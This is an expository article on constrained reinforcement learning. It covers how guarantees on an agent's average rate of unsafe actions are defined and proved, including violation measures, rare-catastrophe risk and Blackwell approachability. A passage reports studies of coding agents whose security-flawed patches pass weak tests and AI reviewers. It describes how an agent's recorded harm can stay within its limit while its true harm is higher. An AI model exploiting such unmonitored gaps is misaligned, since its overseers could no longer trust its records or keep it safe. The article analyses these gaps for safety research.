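# Guarantees on a Learning Agent's Long-Run Rate of Unsafe Actions under Partial Observability

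## The setting: rewards, harm and a limit on the average

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Constrained reinforcement learning, often called "safe" reinforcement learning, adds a second quantity that has to stay low while the reward goes up, such as collisions if the agent drives a robot or security holes if it writes code. The designers choose a limit for that quantity and want a proof that its average will settle at or below the limit, even though the agent starts out knowing little about which actions do harm. *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto, 2024) describes the field's typical problem in a similar way, with the agent maximising expected total reward while keeping the expected total of the second quantity, called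 the cost, under a threshold.

Time runs in rounds, t = 1, 2, 3, …, T. In round t the agent takes an action aₜ and earns a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The action also has a harm signal cₜ between 0 and 1, where 1 means an unsafe action. (The literature mostly calls it a cost or a loss.) In many applications only the values 0 and 1 occur, particularly, as Wachi and colleagues note, when the feedback comes from people. The limit α is the highest average rate of harm that the designers accept, so over a long run they want

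(1/T) Σ cₜ ≤ α,

where the sum takes in all T rounds. With α = 0.05 and a yes-or-no harm signal, that allows one unsafe action in twenty.

Every round counts equally in this average. Much of reinforcement learning instead uses a discounted sum, in which each round counts less than the one before. Suppose the weight shrinks by 1% per round, and an agent behaves perfectly for 500 rounds and then does harm in every later round. Its discounted average harm is below 0.01, but its long-run average is 1. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) limits the long-run average directly, and notes that a bound on discounted harm need not enforce the corresponding bound on the average.

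### Policies, states and regret

A policy, π, gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each situation s. A stationary policy stays the same in every round, but a learning algorithm revises its policy as the rewards and harms come in. The guarantees apply to the algorithm's whole run, including its early mistakes.

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of a world that an agent's actions can change. It consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a). The next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, and the agent always knows the current state. If S has only one state, the agent's current action doesn't affect the choices it faces later, and the MDP is called a bandit problem.

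In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent sees an observation oₜ instead of the state sₜ. Observation o has probability O(o | s) in state s, and the agent has to infer what it can about the state from its observations and actions so far.

Regret, R_T, is the reward that the agent has lost over T rounds compared with a benchmark policy. If the benchmark earns r* per round on average, then

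R_T = T·r* − Σ rₜ.

Lattimore and Szepesvári, in *Bandit Algorithms*, define regret relative to any chosen policy, so a regret figure means little until the benchmark is specified. Under a limit on harm, the usual benchmark is the best stationary policy that respects the limit. Theorists look for regret that grows more slowly than T ("sublinear" regret), because R_T/T then shrinks towards zero and the agent's average reward per round approaches the benchmark's.

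### Risky and Safe

In a simple example, an agent has two actions, Risky and Safe, and the world has one state. Risky earns a reward of 1 and causes harm with probability 0.2. Safe earns 0.4 and never causes harm. The limit on average harm is α = 0.05.

If the agent plays Risky with probability p in every round, its average harm is 0.2p and its average reward is p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.6p. Reward rises with p, so the agent should set p as high as the limit allows. The limit requires 0.2p ≤ 0.05, so p can be at most 0.25. With the best stationary mix, the agent plays Risky in 25% of rounds and earns an average reward of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55.

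| Policy | Average reward | Average harm | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 0.40 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Risky 25% of the time | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Always Risky | 1.00 | 0.20 | −0.45 |

The agent in the last row ignores the limit and has negative regret, because it beats a benchmark that obeys the limit. Over 10,000 rounds it would collect 4,500 more reward than the best permitted mix and cause about 2,000 harms where the limit allows 500. A bound on regret alone is therefore no evidence of good behaviour; it has to come with a bound on harm for the same run. The cautious agent in the first row would collect 1,500 less reward than the best permitted mix over the same 10,000 rounds.

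The limit makes a mixture better than either action alone. Without it, the agent would lose nothing by sticking to one action. *Pure Exploration in Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Carlsson, Basu and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that the best policy for a bandit may have to mix several actions once linear constraints apply. A simulation in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has almost the same form as Risky and Safe, with two actions, a cost limit below the mean cost of the more rewarding one, and a best policy that mixes them 75 to 25.

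Even in an MDP with many states, the agent needs little mixing. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves this for finite MDPs in which every fixed policy eventually settles into a single recurring group of states. Given K limits on long-run average costs, some optimal stationary policy randomises in at most K states, and a linear program finds it. With a single limit, the agent therefore needs to randomise in at most one state. The paper also shows that a round-robin schedule, which needs no randomisation, is optimal in the single-limit case. Here that would mean playing Risky in every fourth round and Safe in the other three, which gives the same 0.55 and 0.05.

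In the example, switching one round from Safe to Risky adds 0.6 to the reward and 0.2 to the expected harm, so each extra unit of expected harm that the designers permit allows three more units of reward. Raising α from 0.05 to 0.06 would therefore raise the best average reward from 0.55 to 0.58.

All of this arithmetic uses the number 0.2, which the learning agent does not have at the start. It has to estimate that number from the harms in its records, so what those records contain matters a great deal.

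### Hidden state and hidden harm

People use "partial observability" for two quite different gaps in what the agent knows.

A robot finding its way around an office building has the first kind. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) opens with such a robot. A corridor sometimes looks like a corner and a turn sometimes overshoots, so the robot is never sure where it is. It therefore keeps a belief state, a probability for each place it might be in, and updates it after every move. In one of the paper's examples, a robot in a four-square corridor starts in one of three squares that look alike, with probability 1/3 for each. After it tries to step east and does not see the goal, its probabilities for the three squares are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45.

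The robot is uncertain of its position, but it can still have a complete count of its collisions if a bumper switch logs every one. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this situation. In its model, the agent never sees the state sₜ, but it receives the cost c(sₜ, aₜ) along with the reward in each round.

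In the simplest case, a robot that cannot see the state earns less reward but can still control its average harm. Suppose that in half of all rounds, at random, somebody stands just round the corner, and that Risky causes a collision with probability 0.4 in those rounds and never in the others. A robot that cannot see round the corner still has a collision in one Risky round out of five on average. It can see this rate in its log, and the 25% mix keeps its average harm at 0.05 and earns 0.55 as before. A robot that could see round the corner would play Risky in all of the empty rounds and a quarter of the occupied ones. Its harm would also average 0.05, but it would earn 0.775.

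A coding agent that submits patches to a software project can have the opposite problem. It may see the full state, because it can read every line of the project, and still never learn that a patch was bad unless a test fails or a person notices. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "silent failure" for a patch that passes the functional checks but keeps or introduces a security hole. In one case, the agent had to repair code that built a shell command from outside input and then ran it. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place. The tests used only benign inputs, so the patch passed and its harm was recorded as 0, although the true harm was 1.

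Such patches are common. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests of a widely used benchmark of repair tasks and re-ran the patches of thirty leading agents. About one in five of the patches that had passed the old tests failed the new ones. A second AI model reviewing the patches catches some of the wrong ones, but far from all. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) gave 90 agent-written patches to three Claude 5.5 models at three levels of effort, and each of the nine combinations accepted at least 45% of the 55 wrong patches. That figure may overstate the problem, because for 32 of the 55 the stronger test possibly demands more than the original bug report did.

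Flaws that slip through can also stay for a long time. Liu (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, followed the issues that AI coding assistants had introduced across some 302,600 commits on the code-hosting site GitHub, and 22.7% of them were still present in the latest version of the code. (Many such issues are mere untidiness, and somebody may have seen them and let them be, so this is only loose evidence about harm that nobody notices.)

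Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, make the same distinction between the two gaps, but for reward instead of the harm in the coding case. They point out that in a POMDP only the state is partly hidden, and the agent always sees its reward. A monitored MDP adds a second process, the monitor, which determines in each round whether the agent sees the reward or a blank. In their example, a human supervisor leaves the room and the feedback stops, but the task does not change, and the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. Lattimore and Szepesvári use the name partial monitoring for the bandit version, in which the learner does not observe its reward.

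The coding agent is worse off in one respect than the agent in a monitored MDP, which can tell from a blank that it has seen nothing. When nobody notices a flawed patch, the record shows a zero, just as it does for a good patch. True harm (what happened) then differs from recorded harm (what reaches the learning algorithm) without any sign of the difference, and an agent can hold its recorded rate at α while its true rate is well above it.

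### Why designers settle for an average

An agent usually has to take a harmful action before it can learn that the action is harmful, so the setting limits average harm instead of using the simpler rule of banning it. The common methods penalise danger only after the event, as *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out, so the agent has no penalty to learn from until something has gone wrong. A hundred trials of Risky cause about 20 harms and still leave a standard error of 0.04 in the agent's estimate of the action's 0.2 probability of harm.

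An agent can, with high probability, keep expected harm within the limit in every episode if it starts with a policy it knows to be strictly below the limit. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) analyses algorithms that do this by mixing the known policy with the untested one, in proportions that depend on the worst harm consistent with the data so far. In the example, Safe is such a known policy. The mixing rule plays Risky in 5% of rounds while the agent cannot rule out that Risky does harm every time, and in 25% once the agent's upper estimate of Risky's harm has fallen to 0.2. Some Risky rounds still end in harm, because the limit applies only to expected harm. If the agent knows of no such policy at the start, the earlier algorithm that Zuo and Stradi build on permits violations while it looks for one.

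## What it can mean for the average to stay below the limit

A bound on average harm can mean several different guarantees, and an agent can satisfy one while violating another. A good test case is an agent that plays Risky half the time for 500 rounds and then plays only Safe for the next 500. Its expected harm is 0.10 per round in the first half and 0 in the second, so its average over the 1,000 rounds is exactly the limit of 0.05.

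Here, hₜ is the expected harm of the policy the agent uses in round t. When the agent plays Risky half the time, hₜ is 0.10, but the harm signal cₜ is either 0 or 1. The records are complete throughout, so recorded harm equals true harm.

### In the limit, or by a stated time

The weakest promise concerns only the infinite run:

limsup (1/T) Σ cₜ ≤ α as T → ∞.

The limsup is the highest level to which the running average keeps returning. Theorists use it because the average may never settle. *Complete Certificates for Long-Run Average Costs* (Bahari Kordabad, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sequence of one 0, two 1s, four 0s, eight 1s and so on, whose average swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. This average meets a limit of 0.5 at its low points but exceeds it at its high points, so an upper bound has to apply to the high points.

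No finite stretch of behaviour affects this promise. An agent that does harm in each of its first million rounds and never again has a long-run average of 0. A finite-time promise is more useful, because it includes an explicit allowance ε(T):

(1/T) Σ cₜ ≤ α + ε(T).

Papers usually state the allowance as a bound on the violation, the total excess over the limit after T rounds. Dividing by T turns it into a rate. If the violation is at most C√T, the average excess is at most C√T/T = C/√T. With C = 1 and α = 0.05:

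| Rounds T | Total excess at most | Average excess at most | Average harm at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.051 |

If the bound on the total excess grows as √T over T rounds, the permitted total keeps growing while the average falls, and making the average ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds. Under other bounds, the average can fall far more slowly. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) prove a bound of order T^0.93 over T episodes, so the average excess is at most of order T^−0.07. With a constant of 1, that limit is still 0.38 after a million episodes, though their simulations did better than the theory.

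The constant is rarely 1. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) studies constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs), which are MDPs with a limit on expected harm. Leaving out logarithms and fixed factors, one of its bounds on the total excess over K episodes is √(S·N·H⁴·K), where S is the number of states, N the largest number of possible next states, and H the number of steps in an episode. Even for a small problem with S = 10, N = 2 and H = 10, this allows an excess of 0.45 per step after 10,000 episodes, which is too large to be useful when the limit is 0.05. After a million episodes, the allowed excess is 0.045 per step.

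### In expectation, with high probability, or on every sequence

Chance affects both what the agent does and what happens to it, so a promise also has to specify which outcomes it includes. There are three common versions:

- in expectation: E[(1/T) Σ cₜ] ≤ α + ε(T)
- with high probability: P[(1/T) Σ cₜ ≤ α + ε(T)] ≥ 1 − δ
- on every realised sequence: (1/T) Σ cₜ ≤ α + ε(T), whatever happens.

A learner can have an expected average of 0.05 if, in one run out of twenty, it settles on a policy that does harm in every round, and it does no harm in the other nineteen. A high-probability guarantee with δ = 0.01 rules out this learner, but sets no limit on the average in 1% of runs.

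Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) show in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* that a limit on an expectation can have strange consequences when events are rare. In their example, a person may be broke at most 30% of the time in expectation. Somebody who has not won the lottery can't buy a yacht, because yacht owners are broke 40% of the time. A lottery winner, however, may squander everything, because winning is so unlikely that what happens afterwards hardly changes the expectation. Haviv had earlier argued that the long-run frequency should have to stay within the limit with probability one. This requirement stops the winner from squandering everything, but it can be impossible to satisfy. In Haviv's example, the limit is 12.5%, but with probability one half the process enters a region where the bad states occur 20% of the time whatever the agent does.

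*Unifying PAC and Regret* (2017) separates high-probability bounds that hold at one T from those that hold at all times at once. Designers who check the average every week need a bound that holds at all times. A high-probability bound may also limit only the expected harm. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026), for example, bounds a sum of the policies' expected costs with probability 1 − δ. The harm that occurs can be higher. The best stationary mix of Risky and Safe causes 500 harms on average in 10,000 rounds, with a standard deviation of 22, so it ends slightly over the limit in about half of all runs.

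An agent that counts its harms can do better than a fixed mix, because it can switch to Safe when the count gets too high. This makes it possible to give a guarantee that holds on every sequence. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) proves one for a related quantity, how often a predicted range misses the true outcome, and assumes nothing about where the data come from. *Conformal Decision Theory* (2023) extends the idea to decisions, provided that some cautious setting reliably brings the risk down within a fixed number of steps. Such guarantees can reduce reward. *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu, 2009) shows that an agent with an average limit on the realised sequence cannot, in general, match the reward it could have earned within the limit had it known the environment's choices in advance.

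### Whether caution can offset harm

Two measures of violation differ only in where they cut off negative numbers. With [x]₊ for the larger of x and 0, they are

signed violation: V = Σ (hₜ − α)

cancellation-free violation: V⁺ = Σ [hₜ − α]₊.

In the test case, each of the first 500 rounds adds 0.05 to both the signed violation and the cancellation-free violation. Each of the last 500 subtracts 0.05 from the signed violation and leaves the cancellation-free one unchanged. The signed violation is therefore 25 − 25 = 0, and the cancellation-free violation is 25.

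The result is the same if the 500 safe rounds come first. The signed violation then never rises above zero, because the early safe rounds offset the later harm. In the original order, it reaches 25 at round 500. A bound of √T that held at every T would narrowly rule out the original order, since √500 is 22.4, but the same bound at T = 1,000 alone would not.

Efroni and colleagues, who drew this distinction for CMDPs, note that a bound on the cancellation-free violation implies the same bound on the signed one, but not the reverse. It can be hard to tell from the notation which one a paper uses. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* bounds [Σ (hₜ − α)]₊, which applies the cut-off outside the sum, so it allows cancellation and equals 0 in the test case.

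Müller and colleagues note that an algorithm can have zero signed violation while being unsafe in every other episode. They ran a standard algorithm, which adds an adjustable penalty for harm, on a small random problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. Its average excess shrank as expected, but individual policies repeatedly exceeded the limit throughout the simulation. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, give automated anaesthesia as a case where later caution can't make up for an earlier excess. Several algorithms, including theirs, now have bounds in which episodes below the limit can't offset those above it.

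A cancellation-free bound also restricts how often the agent can be well over the limit. Every round with hₜ ≥ α + ε adds at least ε to V⁺, so there can be at most V⁺/ε such rounds. For the test case and ε = 0.05, this gives 25/0.05 = 500, which is the actual number of such rounds. With a bound of √T, at most 100,000 of a million rounds can exceed the limit by 0.01 or more. A signed bound gives no such count. Bounding the total V⁺ from such counts requires a count for every ε at once. *Unifying PAC and Regret* proposed this kind of guarantee for lost reward, and *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an algorithm tuned to a single ε can behave arbitrarily at other values.

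The cancellation-free measure has to use expected harm, hₜ. If it used the realised cₜ instead, each harm would add 0.95, and the best permitted mix would have a violation of about 475 after 10,000 rounds.

### Over an episode, or at every step

Many papers divide the run into episodes and compare the policy's expected harm over a whole episode with the limit. Caution at one step can then still offset harm at another step of the same episode, even under a cancellation-free measure. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, rule this out by adding up the excess at each step:

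step-wise violation: Σ [c̄(sₜ, aₜ) − α]₊,

where c̄(s, a) is the expected harm of the action that the agent actually took. This is much stricter than it looks. Risky has an expected harm of 0.2, so each use of it adds 0.15, however rarely the agent plays it. The test-case agent plays Risky about 250 times and has a step-wise violation of about 37.5. The best mix, at 25% Risky, reaches 375 in 10,000 rounds. With a step-wise limit of 0.05, the agent would have to play Safe always and earn 0.40 instead of 0.55.

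Another option is to limit the probability that an episode contains any harm, P(some cₜ = 1) ≤ ξ. This probability is never larger than the expected number of harms, so a limit on the expected number also limits the probability. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) use this fact to relate the two kinds of limit. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that the two are still not equivalent. For example, an agent with a 0.05 chance of harm at each of 20 independent steps causes one harm per episode on average, but 64% of its episodes contain at least one.

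A limit on the next step alone can also lead the agent into a state where no action is safe. In their work on binary feedback, Wachi and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 km/h one metre from a brick wall. They therefore require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all remaining steps of the episode are safe.

### All the training policies, or the last one

The sums so far run over every policy that the agent used while learning. Designers often stop the learning at some point and deploy the policy they have then, and for them the relevant promise is

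h_T ≤ α + ε(T),

where h_T is the expected harm of the last policy. Suppose an algorithm follows the round-robin schedule, with Always Risky in every fourth round. Its average harm is 0.05, and so is that of the "mixture policy", which picks one of the past policies at random and follows it. But if the designers freeze whatever policy is in use when training ends, its harm rate is either 0.2 or 0. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, argue for guarantees on the last policy for this reason.

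In the test case, the last policy has a harm rate of 0, but swapping the two halves would raise that rate to 0.10 without changing the average. A guarantee about the final policy alone does not limit harm during training. If the guarantee covers the current policy at every round t, with an allowed excess of ε(t) = 1/√t, the excesses over T rounds add up to at most 2√T, even if rounds below the limit can't offset rounds above it.

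### Rare catastrophes

In a second test, a policy runs in episodes of 100 steps. In 5% of episodes it faces a situation where it does harm at every step, and in the rest it does no harm. Its expected harm rate is 0.05, so it meets an expected limit of 0.05. Its signed violation is 0, and so is its cancellation-free violation, because its expected harm in each episode equals the limit and there is no excess to add. A high-probability bound on the realised average helps little in a long run, since over 1,000 episodes the average is within about 0.014 of 0.05 in 95% of runs.

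The step-wise violation rises by 95 in every catastrophic episode. A limit of 0.01 on the probability of any harm in an episode would also exclude the policy. By that measure, though, the policy is much better than one that spreads the same harm evenly, because a 0.05 chance of harm at every step leads to some harm in more than 99% of episodes.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) separates the two policies in the right order. It is the average over the worst share q of episodes, and *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) gives the formula

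CVaR_q(Z) = (1/q) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − q to 1,

where Z is the harm in an episode and F⁻¹(u) is the level that Z stays below with probability u. Taking Z as the share of harmful steps and q as 0.1, the catastrophic policy scores 0.5, because half of its worst tenth of episodes are total disasters. The even policy scores about 0.09.

Milder versions of the problem arise whenever a learner optimises under an expected limit. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) compares two limits on the damage in an episode. When damage must stay within 5 units with probability one, the best policy takes exactly 5 units every time. When only the expected damage must stay within 5 units, the best policy decides at random at each step whether to continue, so it takes no damage in one episode out of six and more than 10 units in about one out of seven. *Safe on Average,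 Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) measured the CVaR of policies from common training methods and found violations that their mean costs did not reveal. The same gap exists for language models. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) points out that Safe RLHF, a method for training them on human feedback, typically limits only the expected cost.

The table gives the value of each measure in the two tests, together with the behaviour that a limit on it would still permit.

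| Measure | 500 rounds at 0.10, then 500 at 0 | Catastrophe in 5% of episodes | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | Unaffected | 0.05 | Any finite number of harms |
| Expected average at time T | 0.05 | 0.05 | Rare runs full of harm |
| Realised average, with probability 1 − δ | About 0.05 | About 0.05 in a long run | Any amount of harm in a share δ of runs |
| Signed violation | 0 | 0 | Harm that caution at another time offsets |
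| Cancellation-free violation | 25 | 0 | Rare disasters under a policy with acceptable expected harm |
| Step-wise violation | About 37.5 | 95 per catastrophic episode | Any number of actions with expected harm up to α |
| Harm rate of the last policy | 0 | 0.05 | Any amount of harm during training |
| CVaR, worst 10% of episodes | Needs episodes | 0.5 | With a limit of 0.05, a total disaster in one episode out of 200 |

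## Vector payoffs and Blackwell's approachability theorem

Guarantees that hold on every sequence of events come from game theory. Von Neumann's minimax theorem applies when two players have opposed interests and the payoff is a single number. Each player then has a random mix of actions that does as well against the worst opponent as the player could do after seeing the opponent's mix. Blackwell (1956), in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, extended this to payoffs that are lists of numbers. He asked whether a player can force the average payoff into a chosen set, because two lists can't always be ranked and "at least v" is no longer a meaningful target.

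For an agent under a limit on harm, the payoff vector has two coordinates, harm and reward. The target set S contains the average payoff vectors that the designers would accept. The opponent is the environment, which may do anything, including react to the agent's earlier actions. Few real environments are hostile, but a guarantee against every opponent also covers an environment that drifts or breaks down.

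In the running example, Risky has so far caused harm with a fixed probability of 0.2. Suppose now that the environment picks this probability afresh in each round, as a number y between 0 and 1, and reveals it once the agent has acted. If the agent plays Risky with probability x, the expected payoff vector is

f(x, y) = (xy, 0.4 + 0.6x).

The designers want the average payoff vector to lie in the set S = {harm ≤ 0.05, reward ≥ 0.43}. S is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. It is approachable if the agent has a strategy that shrinks the distance between the average payoff vector and S to zero, whatever the environment does.

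This S is approachable. An agent that plays Risky in 5% of rounds has an expected harm of 0.05y, which is at most 0.05, and earns exactly 0.43. The agent cannot force more than 0.43, because if y = 1 in every round, each use of Risky causes a harm.

Other sets need a strategy that adapts. In *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent*, Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan (2010) describe a game in which the agent picks x, the environment picks y, the payoff is (x, y), and the target is the diagonal x = y. No fixed x keeps the payoff on the diagonal for every y. But in repeated play, the agent can copy the environment's previous choice. The totals of x and y then never differ by more than 1, so their averages after T rounds differ by at most 1/T.

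### Two forms of one condition

Blackwell's theorem gives a test, in two forms, for whether a closed convex set S is approachable. In both forms, x and y are mixed actions, meaning probability distributions over the basic actions.

- **Half-space form.** For every half-space that contains S, the agent has an x that keeps the expected payoff in that half-space for every y.
- **Response form.** For every y, the agent has a reply x that puts the expected payoff in S.

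A half-space is everything on one side of a straight line, or of a plane in higher dimensions. "Harm is at most 0.05" and "harm minus reward is at most −0.38" each describe one. In the half-space form, the agent has to commit before it knows y, but it faces only one such inequality at a time. The agent knows y in the response form, but has to satisfy all the inequalities together.

Abernethy and colleagues prove that the two forms are equivalent. To derive the half-space form from the response form, take any half-space containing S, written as all z with ⟨θ, z⟩ ≤ c, where ⟨θ, z⟩ is the inner product (the sum of the products of matching coordinates). Now consider a game whose payoff is the single number ⟨θ, f(x, y)⟩, which the agent wants to keep low. By the response form, an agent that knows y can choose x so that f(x, y) is in S, which keeps the payoff at or below c. By the minimax theorem,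 the order of moves makes no difference in a game with a single-number payoff, so the agent also has one x that keeps the payoff at or below c against every y, as the half-space form requires.

For the other direction, suppose the response form fails at some y₀. The payoffs that the agent can reach against y₀ then form a convex set that does not intersect S, so a hyperplane lies strictly between the two sets. The half-space on S's side contains S, but the agent cannot reach it while the environment plays y₀, so the half-space form fails too.

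The response form is usually easier to check. The half-space form is the one that yields an algorithm.

### The algorithm and its rate

In each round the agent does the following:

1. It computes the average payoff vector so far, f̄. If f̄ lies in S, it may play anything.
2. Otherwise it finds p, the point of S nearest to f̄.
3. It takes the direction u = f̄ − p, which points from S towards the average.
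4. It picks the x that makes the worst case of ⟨u, f(x, y)⟩ over all y as small as possible.

Step 4 is again a game with a scalar payoff, and a linear program solves it. Blackwell's condition guarantees that the solution satisfies ⟨u, f(x, y) − p⟩ ≤ 0 for every y, so the next expected payoff falls on S's side of the line through p perpendicular to u.

Suppose the agent's average harm is 0.08 and its average reward is 0.60. The nearest point of S is (0.05, 0.60), so u = (0.03, 0). Only the harm component of u is nonzero, so the agent plays Safe. If instead the average harm is 0.01 and the average reward is 0.41, the nearest point is (0.01, 0.43) and u = (0, −0.02), so the agent plays Risky.

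Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues (2026), in *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent*, set out the proof that this works. Let L be the length of the longest possible payoff vector, fₜ the payoff in round t, and dₜ the distance from S to the average after round t. The vectors f̄, p and u are those that the agent computes at the start of round t. The new average is at least as close to S as it is to p, so

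t²dₜ² ≤ ‖(t − 1)u + (fₜ − p)‖² = (t − 1)²dₜ₋₁² + ‖fₜ − p‖² + 2(t − 1)⟨u, fₜ − p⟩.

The last term is zero or negative, because of how the agent chose x. For the same reason, the angle at p between f̄ and fₜ is at least a right angle, which puts fₜ at least as close to p as to f̄. Both fₜ and f̄ have length at most L, so they are at most 2L apart, and ‖fₜ − p‖² is at most 4L². The quantity t²dₜ² therefore grows by at most 4L² per round. (It starts at 4L² or less, since S contains at least one possible payoff.) After T rounds it is at most 4L²T, and so

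d_T ≤ 2L/√T.

The longest payoff vector in the example is (1, 1), so L = √2 and the bound is 0.028 after 10,000 rounds. The algorithm does far better than its bound here because it uses Risky only while average harm is at or below 0.05. Its total expected harm therefore never exceeds the allowance by more than 1, and the average excess is at most 1/T.

The proof treats f as an expected payoff, but real harms are random draws. For random payoffs, Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz (2011), in *Robust approachability and regret minimization in games with partial monitoring*, state that with probability at least 1 − δ, the distance is at most 2L√(2/(δT)) at all times from T onwards. With δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.018 after a million rounds.

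The theorem concerns the average vector, so later caution can offset earlier harm, as it does in the signed violation. Because the bound holds at every T, it also limits how far the average can be from the target set in earlier rounds. The theorem requires the agent to see its payoffs, since more rounds don't help if its signal carries no information about them. It also requires that the agent's actions not change the game it plays next, whereas in a Markov decision process they do.

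### The best reward in hindsight

A guaranteed 0.43 is poor if Risky turns out to be harmless most of the time. Blackwell's algorithm lets the agent play anything while its average is in S, and a natural choice is Risky. But an environment designed against this rule can set y = 1 whenever the agent is about to play Risky and y = 0 whenever it is about to play Safe. The agent then plays Risky once in 20 rounds and earns 0.43. Since y averages only 0.05, playing Risky in every round against the same sequence would have stayed within the limit and earned 1.

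The benchmark behind this comparison is the best reward in hindsight. If y averages ȳ over the run, a fixed mix x causes an average harm of xȳ. The best mix within the limit is therefore x = min(1, 0.05/ȳ), and it earns

r*(ȳ) = 0.4 + 0.6·min(1, 0.05/ȳ).

Mannor and colleagues proved in 2009 that an agent that respects the limit cannot in general attain this benchmark, and the example shows why. Suppose y = 0.1 for the first half of the run and 0 for the second. The average of y is 0.05 and the benchmark is 1. An agent that respects the limit throughout can play Risky in at most half the rounds of the first half, for an average reward of 0.7. It can play Risky in every round of the second half and earn 1, so its average reward over the whole run is at most 0.85.

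Over 10,000 rounds the limit allows 500 harms. An agent that plays Risky in each of the first 5,000 rounds, betting that y will then drop, can expect to cause all 500 by the halfway point. If y falls to 0, the agent earns 1 per round and finishes exactly on the limit. If y falls only to 0.01, the agent has to play Safe for the rest of the run and averages 0.70 per round, while the benchmark for an average y of 0.055 is about 0.95. An agent that causes fewer harms in the first half by sometimes playing Safe falls short of the benchmark if y goes to 0, so no way of playing the first half matches the benchmark in both cases.

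An environment can repeat this strategy forever. It sets y = 0.1 and waits until the agent's average harm has fallen close to the limit. (If the average never falls that far, the agent violates the limit permanently.) It then sets y = 0 for as many rounds as have passed so far, after which the benchmark is 1 and the agent's average reward is about 0.85. Then it starts again, with a stage long enough that earlier rounds have little effect on the averages. Mannor and colleagues use an opponent of this kind in a game with two actions on each side, and show that, infinitely often, the agent's average reward is at most 7/8 when the benchmark is 1.

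### The convex hull of the benchmark

The agent can attain something slightly weaker, the lower convex hull of r*, which is the highest convex function that never exceeds r*. In the example, r* is 1 up to ȳ = 0.05 and then falls as 0.4 + 0.03/ȳ. The hull is the straight line 1 − 3ȳ up to ȳ = 0.1, where it meets r* at 0.7, and equals r* beyond that.

| Average of y | Best reward in hindsight | Reward the agent can guarantee |
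|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.025 | 1.00 | 0.925 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 0.08 | 0.775 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The proof that the hull is attainable applies Blackwell's theorem with y as an extra coordinate of the payoff. The target is the set of triples (harm, reward, ȳ) with harm at most 0.05 and reward at least the hull's value at ȳ. For every y, the reply min(1, 0.05/y) puts the payoff in the target, so the response form of the condition holds. Unlike with the earlier target, the agent must adapt to reach this one, because no fixed mix both earns 1 when y = 0 and stays within the limit when y = 1. With r* in place of the hull, the target would not be convex and the theorem would not apply. Mannor and colleagues also show that no agent can guarantee more than the hull under a single limit on harm.

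The hull in the example is nowhere steeper than 3, so the 2L/√T bound limits the reward shortfall to about 11/√T, or 0.011 after a million rounds. However, the extra coordinate requires the agent to learn y even in rounds where it played Safe, and in practice an agent that avoids an action rarely finds out how dangerous it would have been.

In a more concrete strategy, the agent predicts y before each round and plays the best mix for its prediction. The forecasts have to be calibrated, so that y averages 0.1 over the rounds with a forecast of 0.1, for example. Within each group of rounds that share a forecast, the agent's harm is then at most 0.05 and its reward is r* at the forecast value. Its overall reward is an average of points on the r* curve, and such an average never lies below the hull. In the half-and-half example, the forecasts would be near 0.1 and then near 0, and the agent would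 get a reward of 0.85.

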